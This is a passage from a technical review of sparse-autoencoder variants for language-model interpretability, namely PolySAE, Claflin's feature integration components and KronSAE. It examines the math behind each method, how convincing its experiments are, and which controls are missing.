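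High overall similarity is well above chance, since two random subspaces spanned by 8,192 atoms would agree by less than 2% in this lifted space. But it is weaker evidence for concepts than it may seem. If most of the variation in xx^T lies in a limited set of dimensions, any method that minimises squared error will find nearly the same space. Principal component analysis of the same data would also give a stable result, though few people would call its components the network's concepts.

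However, low individual agreement may understate how much two runs have in common. The atoms for p² + q² and p² − q² have the same eigenvectors, but their inner product is zero, so the pairing scores them as unrelated. The viewer ranks a latent's neighbours by how much the spaces spanned by their eigenvectors overlap, which is a better measure here and would give these two atoms a score of 1. Using this measure to compare training runs would show whether the planes are stable, which matters more for reading shapes than whether each matrix recurs.

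Dooms and colleagues argue that if different autoencoders recover the same structure through different latents, it matters less which decomposition is true than which is interpretable and reconstructs activations competitively. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this argument by showing that each type of SAE makes structural assumptions about how a network encodes concepts, and that these assumptions influence which concepts the SAE can detect. Composite latents are no more neutral, because they replace the assumption of single directions with one of low-rank matrices.

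The disagreement could mean that no true features exist, but it could equally mean that reconstruction and sparsity provide too little information to identify them. Pearce and colleagues, for instance, found that the leading eigenvectors for each digit in their image classifiers were quite stable, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 between training runs. Those eigenvectors belong to a fixed output, the score for a particular digit, whereas an autoencoder's latent is not tied to one. For now, a claim that Qwen has a feature for "de" in names is based on one dictionary with one penalty. It would be more convincing if a latent with the same leading eigenvectors appeared in several runs.

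### Whether the network uses these shapes

None of these results shows that the network uses the shapes. Dooms and colleagues only find and describe the geometry. They say the most useful next step is causal ablation, which means removing a latent's contribution and observing the effect on the output. They also expect that steering could become more reliable, because the weights describe the geometry precisely enough to guarantee that an edit stays on the manifold.

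This should work for a circle centred on the origin, because changing θ while keeping p² + q² constant moves the activation around the circle. The latent then provides the path as well as the plane. The same rule fails for an off-centre circle. On a circle of radius 1 around (3, 0), the point nearest the origin has p = 2 and q = 0. Keeping p² + q² at 4 moves the activation along a circle of radius 2 around the origin, which immediately leaves the actual circle. Guaranteeing the correct path would require an atom that fits the shape, and the published off-centre plots don't establish that the atoms do.

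There is more causal evidence for a related method, though it comes from vision models. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, also decompose activations into multi-dimensional subspaces, and report that the resulting features allow fine-grained steering. As a first test of quadratic latents in language models, researchers could copy the experiment that Engels and colleagues ran on weekdays. They would move an activation within the plane that a composite latent identifies, leave the rest of the activation unchanged, and check whether the model's answer changes to match the new position.

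## Adding products of sparse features to the decoder

PolySAE multiplies latents that a person can already inspect, whereas a bilinear autoencoder multiplies projections of the activation. PolySAE, which Koromilas and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, keeps the encoder of an ordinary SAE, so each latent still responds to one direction. Only the decoder uses the products, when it turns the code z back into an activation.

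### Linear, quadratic and cubic terms

The decoder adds up four parts:

x̂ = b_dec + y1 + λ2 y2 + λ3 y3

The bias b_dec is constant, and y1 is a sum of atoms, each multiplied by its latent, as in an SAE. The term y2 contains products of two latents, and y3 contains products of three. Training also sets the coefficients λ2 and λ3. If both are zero, the model is an ordinary SAE.

Learning a separate vector for every pair is impractical, and 16,384 latents also form 733 billion triples. Koromilas and colleagues therefore first mix the latents into a smaller set of weighted sums, or modes:

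m_r = U_1r z_1 + U_2r z_2 + ...

The matrix U has a row for each latent and a column for each mode. All three parts of the decoder use the same modes:

y1 = Σ m_r c_r

y2 = Σ m_r² g_r

y3 = Σ m_r³ h_r

where c_r, g_r and h_r are learned vectors in activation space. The linear part uses every mode, while y2 and y3 use only the first few. GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 entries, gets 768 modes, and the decoder squares and cubes the first 64. In the three larger models it squares and cubes the first 128.

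The columns of U have length one and are perpendicular to each other, which prevents two modes from becoming near copies. Each gradient step disturbs this property, so the training procedure restores it afterwards with a standard matrix factorisation.

An ordinary SAE of this size for GPT-2 small has about 25.2 million parameters, and PolySAE adds 688,130, or 2.7%. About 590,000 of these are in the vectors c_r, which don't allow the linear part to represent anything new, because an ordinary decoder matrix can already equal any combination of U and the c_r. The vectors for squared and cubed modes add only 98,304. The overhead grows with activation width, and the same formula gives 7.8% for Gemma-2-2B. Training on GPT-2 small took 108 minutes instead of 90 and used 10% more GPU memory.

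### How a latent's contribution depends on its company

Take two latents with the values 2 and 3, and a mode that gives each of them a weight of 0.5.

| Active latents | Mode | Squared mode |
|---|---|---|
| First only, at 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second only, at 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Both | 2.5 | 6.25 |

Since (1 + 1.5)² = 1² + 1.5² + 2 × 1 × 1.5, the total of 6.25 is 3.25 from the latents' own squares plus 3 from the pair. If λ2 is 1, switching on the first latent adds g_r when the second latent is off, and 4 times g_r when the second latent is at 3. In an SAE, it would add the same vector in both cases.

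A latent's own strength matters too. If the first latent is active alone and rises from 2 to 4, its linear contribution doubles but its square quadruples, so the direction of its total contribution changes. In general, a small increase in latent i changes the reconstruction, per unit of increase, by

Σ U_ir (c_r + 2 λ2 m_r g_r + 3 λ3 m_r² h_r)

where g_r and h_r are zero for modes that the decoder does not square or cube. This sum takes the place of the SAE's fixed atom. It equals the latent's linear atom, Σ U_ir c_r, only when the squared and cubed modes are zero. A label based on the linear atom therefore describes only part of what the latent does in a given text.

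A single mode can't represent only the product of two latents, because squaring the mode also produces the square of each latent. Two modes can, by the same identity that expresses x1 x2 using two squared projections. For example, suppose the latents are 2 and 3, and one mode gives them weights of 1/√2 and 1/√2 while the other gives them 1/√2 and −1/√2. The squares of the two modes are 12.5 and 0.5, and half their difference is 6, the product of the latents.

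In the main experiments, 64 latents are active on each token, which makes 2,016 active pairs. In GPT-2 small, all of them feed the same 64 squared modes. The vector that one pair adds is

2 λ2 z_i z_j Σ U_ir U_jr g_r

so a latent has 64 weights with which to form products with all 16,383 others. If training changes the "star" latent's weights to suit its combination with "coffee", its products with other latents change as well, along with its linear atom. Koromilas and colleagues chose this sharing deliberately, to favour a few reusable ways of combining features. But it also means that the decoder never learns any pair separately.

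### Better probing, similar reconstruction

Koromilas and colleagues trained TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions of both SAEs and PolySAEs on one layer of each of four models. Every dictionary had 16,384 latents. They used 300 million tokens for GPT-2 small and 500 million for each of the others. They ran single-latent probing on six datasets, covering professions, news topics, languages, programming languages, product categories and sentiment. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are positive with the share of positive texts that are flagged. The table gives the average F1 score over the six datasets in percent, first for the SAE and then for the PolySAE.

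| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 67.1 → 77.9 | 65.7 → 78.0 | 65.7 → 77.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 71.2 → 77.0 | 65.0 → 77.3 | 64.2 → 74.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75.9 → 81.9 | 64.6 → 76.4 | 64.4 → 72.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 67.7 → 68.4 | 64.8 → 69.4 | 60.9 → 65.6 |

PolySAE scores higher in 65 of the 72 comparisons, with an average gain of 8.3 points. The gain falls steadily with model size, from 11.7 points on GPT-2 small to 3.3 on Gemma-2-2B. However, the dictionary size stays the same while the activations get wider, so the number of latents per activation entry also falls, from 21 to 7. The experiments don't separate the effect of model size from the effect of having fewer latents per entry.

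Part of the average gain comes from weak baselines. On the Pythia models, the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs score 6 to 12 points below the TopK SAE, which leaves more room for improvement. Comparing the best SAE with the best PolySAE for each model gives an average gain of 6.2 points, and the gain on Gemma-2-2B is 1.7. The largest gain by dataset, 15.7 points on average, is in identifying which language a text is in. A text's language is hardly a combination of two other concepts, so any benefit from the product terms there must be indirect.

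Koromilas and colleagues suggest such an indirect benefit, in which the higher-order terms absorb variation due to context and leave each latent focused on one concept. In support, they report that going from one probed latent to five helps PolySAE less than the SAE in 9 of 12 configurations. Adding these improvements to the single-latent scores gives the five-latent scores, where PolySAE's average lead shrinks to 5.5 points. For TopK on Gemma-2-2B, the SAE scores higher, with 84.6 against 77.6 for PolySAE. A smaller improvement is a good sign only if the final score is at least as high, which is not the case there.

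They also measured how far apart a latent's values are on positive and negative texts, using the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount the values in one group would have to shift to match the distribution of the other. PolySAE's distances are about 2 to 10 times larger than the SAE's. But this distance doubles if all the latent's values double, and nothing in the method ensures that PolySAE's latents have the same scale as the SAE's. A typical row of U has length √(768/16384), or about 0.22, in GPT-2 small. Unless the vectors c_r are long enough to compensate, the linear atoms are short, and the latents need larger values to produce the same reconstruction. Dividing each latent by its standard deviation before measuring the distance would show whether the groups are better separated.

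Adding the products hardly changes reconstruction. At the reported precision, PolySAE's squared error is higher than the standard sparse autoencoder's in seven configurations, lower in three and equal in two. Cross-entropy recovery differs by at most 0.003.

### Separating the products from the rest of the decoder

PolySAE can copy any SAE by setting λ2 and λ3 to zero, so with perfect training its error would never be higher. It doesn't reconstruct better overall, perhaps because these activations contain little structure that 64 or 128 squared modes can capture, or because training did not find that structure. Koromilas and colleagues also varied the number of squared and cubed modes on GPT-2 small and saw no improvement beyond 64. They take this as evidence that interactions are low-dimensional, but they would also have seen no improvement if the product terms did little for reconstruction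 at any size.

Their ablation on GPT-2 small, where the comparable SAE scores 67.1, changes the decoder in steps.

| Decoder | Decoder parameters | Squared error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial with a shared projection | 37.7 million | 0.58 | 76.0 |
| With low-rank products | 13.3 million | 0.53 | 75.0 |
| With orthonormal columns as well (PolySAE) | 13.3 million | 0.55 | 77.9 |

The first decoder already scores 8.9 points above the SAE, so neither the low rank nor the orthonormal columns can explain most of the gain. The differences between the three rows are small compared with the 3.5-point difference that Chanin's audit required for single-run accuracies on the standard SAEBench probe, although F1 scores may vary by a different amount. It is unclear exactly what the first row describes, because a single shared projection with 768 modes would need about 14.4 million parameters, while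 37.7 million is the size of three full decoder matrices.

All three versions include the quadratic and cubic terms. No ablation fixes λ2 and λ3 at zero throughout training while keeping U, its orthonormal columns and the vectors c_r. In such a test, the probing gain would come from how PolySAE parameterises its linear part if F1 stayed near 78, and from the higher-order terms if F1 fell to about 67.

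Even then, the gain could come from the squares of individual latents. Subtracting those squares from y2 would leave only products of different latents, and comparing this version with one that had only squares would show which matters. A simpler check, which needs no retraining, is to remove y2 from a trained PolySAE and measure how much the error rises. This would at least show how much the trained decoder relies on y2.

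### Interaction weights and co-occurrence

To argue that PolySAE learns composition, Koromilas and colleagues compare the interaction strength of two latents with how often they are active together. They define the interaction strength B_ij as λ2 times the length of Σ U_ir U_jr g_r, which depends only on the decoder's weights. Across pairs of latents in GPT-2 small, the correlation between B_ij and co-occurrence is 0.06. For the ordinary SAE, they instead correlate co-occurrence with the covariance of the two latents' values, and get 0.82. They conclude that interaction weights are largely independent of surface statistics.

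B_ij and covariance are different kinds of quantity, since B_ij is computed from weights and covariance from activations. For latents that are either 0 or 1, covariance is how often both are active minus the product of how often each is active. With 64 of 16,384 latents active, the average latent is active on 0.4% of tokens, so that product is typically around 0.0015%. Covariance therefore follows co-occurrence almost by definition, and we can learn little about the SAE from the value of 0.82.

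A low correlation for the decoder weights isn't evidence of composition either, because random weights would also give a value near zero. A fairer comparison would use the same kind of quantity on both sides, such as the covariance of PolySAE's own latents, or the similarity of an SAE's atoms. (As defined, B_ij would also be negative for every pair if λ2 stayed at the negative value it has at the start of training, so its size is presumably what counts.)

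Koromilas and colleagues are most interested in pairs that have strong interaction weights but seldom occur together. B_ij is hardest to interpret for these pairs. If two latents are never active on the same token, their pair vector has no effect on the loss, so its length depends entirely on the weights that each latent has learned for its other partners. A better measure would be the average size of the pair's contribution on tokens where both latents are active, together with how much removing it increases the error.

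Next, Koromilas and colleagues tested how many of the interactions a person could understand. The 10,000 latents with the highest total activation form about 50 million pairs, of which 292,361 had a non-negligible interaction strength. For 70,000 of these, they gave GPT-4o-mini each latent's typical tokens, along with texts in which both latents were active, and asked it to rate from 0 to 1 how well each text matched the composite concept that the two latents implied. It rated 8,550 pairs (12%) above 0.9, and Koromilas and colleagues treat this number as a lower bound on the additional concepts.

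But the prompt includes nothing about the pair's vector or its effect on the reconstruction. An additive pair such as "Paris" and "France" could also score highly, since texts that activate both would match the combined description. The count would be more informative if compared with the rate for control pairs that co-occur equally often but have negligible interaction strength. Without that comparison, the count shows that many strongly weighted pairs consist of interpretable features that fit together.

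### What the Starbucks example can show

The best-known pair combines a latent for "star" with one for "coffee" and "tea". Both are active on "Starbucks" in a text about beer with an added espresso shot. The ordinary SAE's latent for the same word responds to company names such as Apple and Google. Other pairs combine latents for "economic" and "Times" on "Economist", and for "-ers" and "administration" on "Administrators". A three-way example combines latents for "-ing", "stock" and "invest" on the name Investing.com.

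A product term lets the decoder add a direction for the brand, but the decoder still can't distinguish the company from a film star mentioned in an article about coffee. It receives only the code, so if both latents have the same values in the two texts, it adds the same brand direction to both reconstructions. Only the encoder can separate the two cases, by keeping one of the latents inactive in the article about the star. The text about espresso doesn't test this, because the coffee latent could be responding to the topic instead of the brand name. A useful control would put a film star's name in the same sentence and check whether both latents are still active on the name.

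The steering experiment doesn't directly test the interactions, because it uses only the latents' linear decoder directions. Koromilas and colleagues chose 27 combined concepts from their examples, such as the Keystone pipeline for "Canada" and "oil", and wrote 12 prompts for each. They added a multiple of d_i + d_j, the sum of the two latents' directions, to GPT-2's activations and recorded the target word's rank among the model's predictions. PolySAE's directions improved the rank in 230 of the 324 cases compared with no steering, and worsened it in 3. They beat the SAE's directions on 21 of the 27 concepts, by an average of 41.5 places.

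The experiment doesn't use the pair's own vector. It tests whether PolySAE's linear atoms are useful for steering, and their success counts slightly against the argument that a sum cannot express the combined concept. The choice of concepts also favours PolySAE, since they come from pairs that PolySAE had already represented well. The baseline SAE sometimes does better than the ranking suggests. On the pipeline prompt, its directions produced "Trans Mountain pipeline", which is also a Canadian oil pipeline.

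As a second check, Koromilas and colleagues estimated a direction for each of the 27 concepts by subtracting the mean activation on 20 sentences without the concept from the mean on 20 sentences with it. The average cosine similarity between this direction and the sum d_i + d_j was 0.372 for PolySAE and 0.311 for the SAE, and they counted 14 of the concepts as ties. Testing the interaction itself would require adding the pair's vector to d_i + d_j and comparing the result with adding a random vector of the same length or the vector of an unrelated pair.

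### Claflin's identity and integration components

Claflin (2026) proposes in *Feature Integration Spaces* that networks store two kinds of information in the same activations. "Feature identity" records which concepts are present, and "feature integration" records how they combine. For example, "surprise" leads to joy when combined with "birthday" but to anxiety when combined with "diagnosis". If this dual encoding hypothesis is right, latents that respond to seemingly unrelated concepts may represent a relationship between them rather than being an accident of compression.

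The architecture adds two components to an SAE with 50,000 latents. The linear component gives each latent a second vector and adds these up in proportion to the latents' values. For the nonlinear component, each latent has an embedding v_i of 300 numbers, and the model computes, separately for each of the 300 coordinates,

½ [(Σ v_i z_i)² − Σ (v_i z_i)²]

This formula comes from neural factorisation machines, which predict outcomes from combinations of features. For the values 2 and 3 with weights of 0.5, it gives ½ (6.25 − 3.25) = 1.5, the product of the weighted values 1 and 1.5. It therefore removes the latents' own squares, which PolySAE keeps. The formula printed in the paper, presumably by mistake, applies the ½ only to the first term, which would give −0.125. A small network with a ReLU then processes the 300 numbers, so the component's output is not purely pairwise.

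Claflin tried two ways of training this on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, using 5 million tokens from Wikipedia articles. In sequential training, the two components learn to predict the error that a finished SAE leaves. This lowered the error on held-out text by 23.4%, from 0.367 to 0.281. In joint training, the SAE and both components learn together. This gave an error of 0.162, about 41% lower than an ordinary SAE's 0.275.

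Both baselines are weaker than the first SAE that Claflin trained, which had an error of 0.136, lower than the joint model's. For the sequential comparison, Claflin restricted this SAE to its 250 largest latents, which raised its error to 0.367, so the components were partly reducing error that the restriction had added. The paper does not explain why the SAE in the joint comparison is so much worse than the first one. Unless the error scales differ, the 41% shows an advantage over an SAE with much higher error than an SAE on this layer can achieve.

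### A linear correction is still a sum

Claflin credits the linear component with 95.5% of the correction in sequential training, and calls it integration too. But if W_dec is the SAE's decoder matrix and W contains the second vectors, the two contributions add up to

W_dec z + W z = (W_dec + W) z

The linear component is an ordinary additive decoder with different atoms, so it can't represent how "surprise" changes meaning next to "birthday". In sequential training, it can help by refitting the atoms to the reduced set of latents. In joint training, it adds no expressive power, so any benefit must come from how training proceeds. Training two matrices for the same role may simply speed up learning in a short run.

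The joint model's components are easier to compare by their effect on the network's predictions. Claflin replaced the activations with reconstructions and measured the KL divergence between the network's original and new next-token probabilities, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more.

| Components added to the SAE | Reduction in KL divergence | Improvement in cross-entropy |
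|---|---|---|
| Linear only | 50.9% | 25.7% |
| Nonlinear only | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Both | 51.9% | 26.2% |

Claflin emphasises that the nonlinear component achieves 16.5% of the total improvement with 3% of the parameters. The 16.5% is the improvement from the nonlinear component alone divided by the improvement from both components together (8.6/51.9). Adding the nonlinear component to the linear one reduces the divergence by only one more percentage point, about 2% of the total improvement. Claflin acknowledges that the two gains overlap heavily and that most feature computation may be of lower order.

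A large linear share does not by itself rule out products, because a sum can approximate part of a product. In the opening example, where two features were each present half the time, the best additive fit explained two thirds of the variance of ab. For independent features that are present with probability p, that share is 2p/(1 + p). The joint model keeps 1,024 of its 50,000 latents active, so p is about 0.02 and the share is only about 4%. If products of independent latents caused most of the missing structure, an additive correction would therefore recover very little of it. It could recover more if the latents often occurred together, since a sum approximates their product better. The small extra gain from the nonlinear component suggests that products of independent latents don't cause most of the missing structure, or that 300 shared coordinates are too few to capture them.

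Linear corrections may also help for a simpler reason. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map from activations to the errors of existing SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the SAE, and generally less for larger dictionaries with more active latents. They infer that SAEs largely fail to learn some linear subspaces of the activations. Claflin's correction takes the latents as input instead of the activation, so the measurements aren't identical, but a linear correction could reduce this kind of error without any features interacting.

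In middle layers, the error that the linear map could not predict stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed sparsity. Products of features might account for some of this error, but neither Claflin nor Koromilas and colleagues tested whether their nonlinear terms reduce it.

Claflin also bases the case for missing structure on Gurnee's 2024 finding that SAE reconstructions disturbed a model's predictions several times more than random errors of the same size. Claflin reproduced this with a factor of about 3, which the sequential model reduced to 2.1. But as Engels, Smith and Tegmark note, later work found that the effect disappears if the random error points along the difference between two real activations. Such a large effect on the output may therefore be normal for errors that resemble real activations, in which case it would not be evidence of missing integration.

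### Controls for the nonlinear component

To see what the nonlinear component had learned, Claflin trained a second SAE, with 7,500 latents, on its internal values. Claflin then compared texts that were either formal or casual and either emotional or neutral, and latent 4022 varied most across these four conditions. Claflin scaled this latent by different factors and recorded how the scores of twelve words changed, three for each condition, such as "therefore" for formal and neutral or "totally" for casual and emotional. The effects of formality and emotion on these changes were not additive (p = 0.027).

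This statistical interaction is between categories of output words. If a latent lowers the scores of "totally", "literally" and "absolutely" and leaves the other nine words alone, the change is nonzero in only one of the four categories. That counts as an interaction between formality and emotion even if the latent is an ordinary additive feature for those three words. The result therefore doesn't show that the network combines a formality feature with an emotion feature. The controls don't rule out an additive feature, but they make a general artefact less likely, since changing the linear component's weights produced no such interaction, and neither did a latent that had not responded to the four conditions.

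The other main evidence for dual encoding is that the jointly trained SAE's latents fall into two groups by the squared length of their weight vectors, with averages of about 0.05 and 0.37. An ordinary SAE has a single group around 0.4. Latents with short vectors put 83% of their total weight into the two integration components, compared with 71% for the others. Claflin interprets this as integration separating spontaneously from identity. However, the loss depends only on W_dec + W, so a latent can have a short vector in one matrix and a long one in the other without affecting the reconstruction. Claflin also reports a correlation of 0.987 between squared length and the share of weight that goes directly into the reconstruction. If both come from the SAE's own weights, this is less surprising than it looks, because a latent with small direct weights will tend to have a small direct share.

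Claflin also describes the integration latents as largely opaque to direct inspection. Judging by the texts that activated them most, they mostly responded to words like "that" or to punctuation marks. The features in PolySAE's pairs at least have their own typical tokens. Claflin's first SAE does contain separate latents for emotion and formality, numbers 21607 and 21781, so one could test their interaction directly by varying them together with the nonlinear component switched on and off. The test would show whether the component changes their joint effect on the output beyond the sum of their separate effects.

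## Building each latent from two smaller latents

KronSAE, which Kurochkin and colleagues introduced in May 2025 and later revised, moves the products from the decoder to the encoder, where they determine which latents are active and how strongly. Its original purpose was to reduce the encoder's computation. With 32,768 latents, an ordinary encoder multiplies the activation by 32,768 weight vectors, while the decoder only adds up the 50 or so atoms in use.

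### From two short lists to a grid

KronSAE divides its latents into groups called heads. Each head first computes two short lists of smaller latents, m bases and n extensions, each with its own weight vector, bias and ReLU. Every pairing of a base and an extension then gives one full latent. If base i has the value s_i and extension j has the value t_j, the full latent is

z_ij = √(s_i t_j)

The name comes from the Kronecker product, which contains all pairwise products of the entries of two lists. A head with 4 bases and 8 extensions needs 12 weight vectors and produces 32 latents. TopK then keeps the largest latents across all heads, and the decoder receives only these, not the bases or extensions.

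Suppose one such head has four bases with values 9, 4, 1 and 0, and eight extensions, of which the first two have values 4 and 1 and the rest are 0. If the cutoff for the 50 largest latents across all heads is 2.5, three latents from this head are kept.

| | Extension 1 (4) | Extension 2 (1) | Extensions 3–8 (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base 1 (9) | 6, kept | 3, kept | 0 |
| Base 2 (4) | 4, kept | 2 | 0 |
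| Base 3 (1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Base 4 (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the square root, the three survivors would be 36, 16 and 9. TopK would still keep the same three, because the root doesn't change their order, but they would add much more to the reconstruction. If we ignore biases, doubling an activation's length doubles both parents and quadruples their product, so an additive decoder would make the reconstruction four times as long. With the square root, the reconstruction only doubles in length.

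### A soft version of AND

Kurochkin and colleagues call this rule mAND. They adapted it from an operator that Lowe and colleagues (2021), in *Logical Activation Functions*, derived as a cheap approximation to a logical AND of two independent probabilities. Its inputs are log-odds, which are positive when something is more likely than not, and *Adaptive n-ary Activation Functions for Probabilistic Boolean Logic* (2022) gives it as

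min(y1, y2, y1 + y2)

For inputs of 2 and 3, the older operator gives 2, and for 2 and −1 it gives −1. Kurochkin and colleagues describe mAND as more restrictive because it gives 0 whenever either input is negative. But applying a ReLU to the older operator would give 0 in the same cases. The two differ more when both inputs are positive. For 9 and 0.25, the older operator gives 0.25 and mAND gives 1.5, so under mAND a large input partly makes up for a small one.

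No parent can make up for one that is at zero. An ordinary latent such as the ReLU(s + t − 1) of the opening example reaches 8 when s is 9 and t is 0. The mAND latent stays at 0 there. In geometric terms, an ordinary ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, and a KronSAE latent is active only in the wedge where two such regions overlap. (The published code adds 0.00001 under the root, so an inactive latent is really about 0.003.)

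The rule also restricts which latents can be active together. For any two bases and two extensions,

z_11 z_22 = z_12 z_21

since both sides equal √(s_1 s_2 t_1 t_2). If TopK keeps z_11 and z_22, it must therefore also keep z_12 or z_21, except in a tie, because these can't both fall below the cutoff. In the grid, the first latent is 6 and the one for base 2 and extension 2 is 2. If the text contained only those two concepts, the head would still give the mixed pairs values of 3 and 4, and both would be selected before the second real concept. Tensor product representations use roles to prevent this kind of mix-up between the parts of two combinations.

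### What longer lists save

The number of latents is the number of heads times m times n, so a dictionary of fixed size can have many heads with short lists or few heads with long ones. For 32,768 latents the options include these:

| Bases and extensions | Heads | Weight vectors | Share of an ordinary encoder | Other latents sharing a parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 8,192 | 32,768 | 100% | 2 |
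| 4 and 4 | 2,048 | 16,384 | 50% | 6 |
| 4 and 8 | 1,024 | 12,288 | 37.5% | 10 |
| 8 and 8 | 512 | 8,192 | 25% | 14 |
| 16 and 16 | 128 | 4,096 | 12.5% | 30 |

Lists of length two don't reduce the number of weight vectors. Longer lists do, but more latents then have to share each vector. Kurochkin and colleagues found in training that longer lists need less compute but can reconstruct worse. Using more heads with shorter lists improved reconstruction but made the latents slightly less interpretable.

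By the paper's formula, processing an activation of 2,048 entries with 50 active latents takes about 67.2 million multiplications in an ordinary TopK SAE and 25.3 million in KronSAE with lists of 4 and 8. The saving is a smaller share of the total computation when the language model is included, because running the first 12 layers of Pythia-1.4B takes roughly 600 million multiplications per token. Reducing the encoder's computation therefore matters most to someone who stores the activations and trains many dictionaries on them.

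The decoder keeps its full size, so factorising the encoder alone can remove at most half of an SAE's weights. With lists of 4 and 8, KronSAE has about 31% fewer weights than an ordinary SAE. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) reduces the decoder's parameters too, without using products. Each atom uses only a few entries of the activation, and the encoder shares the decoder's weights. On Qwen2.5-3B, atoms with 7 nonzero entries cut the number of learned decoder values by a factor of 293 and kept 84% of the dense SAE's cross-entropy recovery.

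### The decoder is still a sum

In the example, the reconstruction is the bias plus 6 times the atom for base 1 and extension 1, plus 4 and 3 times the atoms of the other two surviving latents. The factorisation restricts when a latent is active, but not what it adds to the reconstruction. Each of the 32 latents has its own fixed atom, and the decoder does not require latents that share a parent to have similar atoms.

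An ordinary SAE with the same atoms and the same number of active latents could therefore produce any reconstruction that KronSAE can. If KronSAE has a lower error, either training found better atoms or the encoder computed better values for them. Mendoza-Smith's experiments suggest a way to tell which. They replace the trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks atoms one at a time, always taking the one that best matches the part of the activation still unexplained. Running it on the decoders of KronSAE and a TopK SAE would compare their atoms without their encoders.

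Kurochkin and colleagues initialise each atom as the sum of its two parents' weight vectors, scaled to length one, so atoms that share a parent start out related. If the parents' weight vectors are perpendicular to each other and equally long, two such atoms begin with a cosine similarity of 1/2. After training, the atoms still form tight clusters by head and by parent, but part of this structure was present at initialisation.

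### Reconstruction at equal compute

The experiments use activations from one middle layer each of Qwen2.5, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. The dictionaries have 32,768 to 131,072 latents, of which usually 50 are active per token. Including preliminary work, the experiments took about 330 days of computing on a single H100 graphics card. The main comparison measures explained variance at equal compute, so the encoder that needs less compute can be trained on more tokens or given more latents.

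An earlier version of the paper concludes that KronSAE reconstructs better than TopK SAEs with far fewer parameters. The current abstract claims only that KronSAE matches strong baselines at equal compute, with an encoder that needs less compute as an additional benefit. The advantage over TopK was larger on Pythia-1.4B than on Qwen2.5 when training used 500 million or 1 billion tokens. Kurochkin and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen head count and list lengths can cancel the gains in both efficiency and quality.

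Small performance differences between encoders are weak evidence about the features they find. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder stays frozen at random values. It reports only modestly worse cross-entropy for the frozen versions, and a gap of 3–8% when probing with five latents. Comparing a trained KronSAE with one whose parents are frozen at random values would show how much of KronSAE's performance depends on learning which concepts to pair.

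### Recovering known groups

Kurochkin and colleagues used artificial data to test whether KronSAE finds features that tend to occur together. They generated sparse vectors with known correlations between their entries and compressed each vector to 64 numbers with a small autoencoder like the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained SAEs with 256 latents, 8 of them active, and compared the similarities between atoms with the true correlations using the RV coefficient, which equals 1 when the table of similarities is proportional to the table of correlations.

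| Dictionary | Mean RV over eight sets of correlations |
|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.12 |
| KronSAE, 8 heads, lists of 2 and 16 | 0.17 |
| KronSAE, 2 heads, lists of 4 and 32 | 0.22 |
| KronSAE, 4 heads, lists of 8 and 8 | 0.23 |
| KronSAE, 4 heads, lists of 2 and 32 | 0.30 |

KronSAE's advantage was three- to sixfold in an earlier version of the test. A better method for matching latents to the true features reduced it to between 1.4 and 2.5 times. The small autoencoder itself scored 0.59, so KronSAE still misses much of the structure. KronSAE's initialization may also explain part of its lead, since atoms that start in groups more easily end up resembling grouped correlations. A TopK SAE whose decoder starts from the same sums of vectors would be a fairer baseline.

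### Labels and absorption

To measure interpretability, Kurochkin and colleagues had the language model Qwen3-14B write a short label for each latent from 16 texts that strongly activated it. The model then used the label to judge whether the latent was active on each of up to 128 other texts, half of which activated it. The score averages the model's accuracy on the active and inactive texts, so random guessing gives 0.5. A second version of the test highlights words in the texts, and the model judges whether the latent was active on those words.

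The KronSAE paper reports that its latents are more interpretable than the baselines'. The size of this gain matters because Chanin found that, on a similar test in SAEBench, a difference between two single runs is trustworthy only if it is at least 0.016. Among closely related Matryoshka SAEs, random seeds and the stage of training affected the SAEBench score more than the design did.

Feature absorption occurs when a general latent stays inactive on inputs that a more specific one covers. It should be less of a problem for the parents, because a base has to be positive whenever any of its full latents is active. But the general concept may exist only as a base, which has no atom and doesn't appear in the code. Kurochkin and colleagues caution that the designs with many heads, which reconstruct best, may have more absorption. Chanin's audit didn't include the absorption score, so it gives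 no threshold for telling a real difference in absorption from noise.

### How a latent relates to its parents

Kurochkin and colleagues also labeled the parents in several heads and compared them with the latents those parents produce. Interpretability scores are in brackets where the paper gives them.

| One parent | Other parent | Their latent |
|---|---|---|
| The suffix "-like", compass directions, spiritual concepts | Spiritual concepts and the word "as" (0.80) | Spirituality and metaphysical essence (0.93) |
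| The same base | Specific terms, names and abbreviations (0.66) | Steroids and hormones (0.84) |
| Geographic and spatial terms (0.78) | Decimal digits and proper nouns (0.79) | The state of Illinois (0.95) |
| Geographic and spatial terms (0.78) | The number three in various forms (0.84) | Place names (0.91) |
| Scientific instruments and acronyms (0.71) | Forms of "to have" (0.91) | Antiviral therapy and other medical treatment (0.87) |

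The first row shows the pattern Kurochkin and colleagues consider most typical, in which one parent has several meanings and the other selects one of them. Illinois is a looser example of this pattern. The place names take their meaning from only one parent, which the researchers say happens often, usually when the other parent has a broad meaning and a low score. Steroids and antiviral therapy appear in neither parent's label. The researchers suggest the strength of the parents may carry meaning here, but they can't rule out errors in the labels.

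Even the typical pattern is weaker evidence of composition than it seems. Suppose 16 unrelated concepts were placed at random in a grid with four bases as rows and four extensions as columns. Each base would have to be positive on all four concepts in its row, and each extension on all four in its column, so each parent's label would be a list of unrelated things. A base and an extension would share only the concept where they cross, and that concept would look like the intersection of their meanings. To show that heads use meaningful parts, one would have to show that concepts in the same row have more in common than concepts from different heads.

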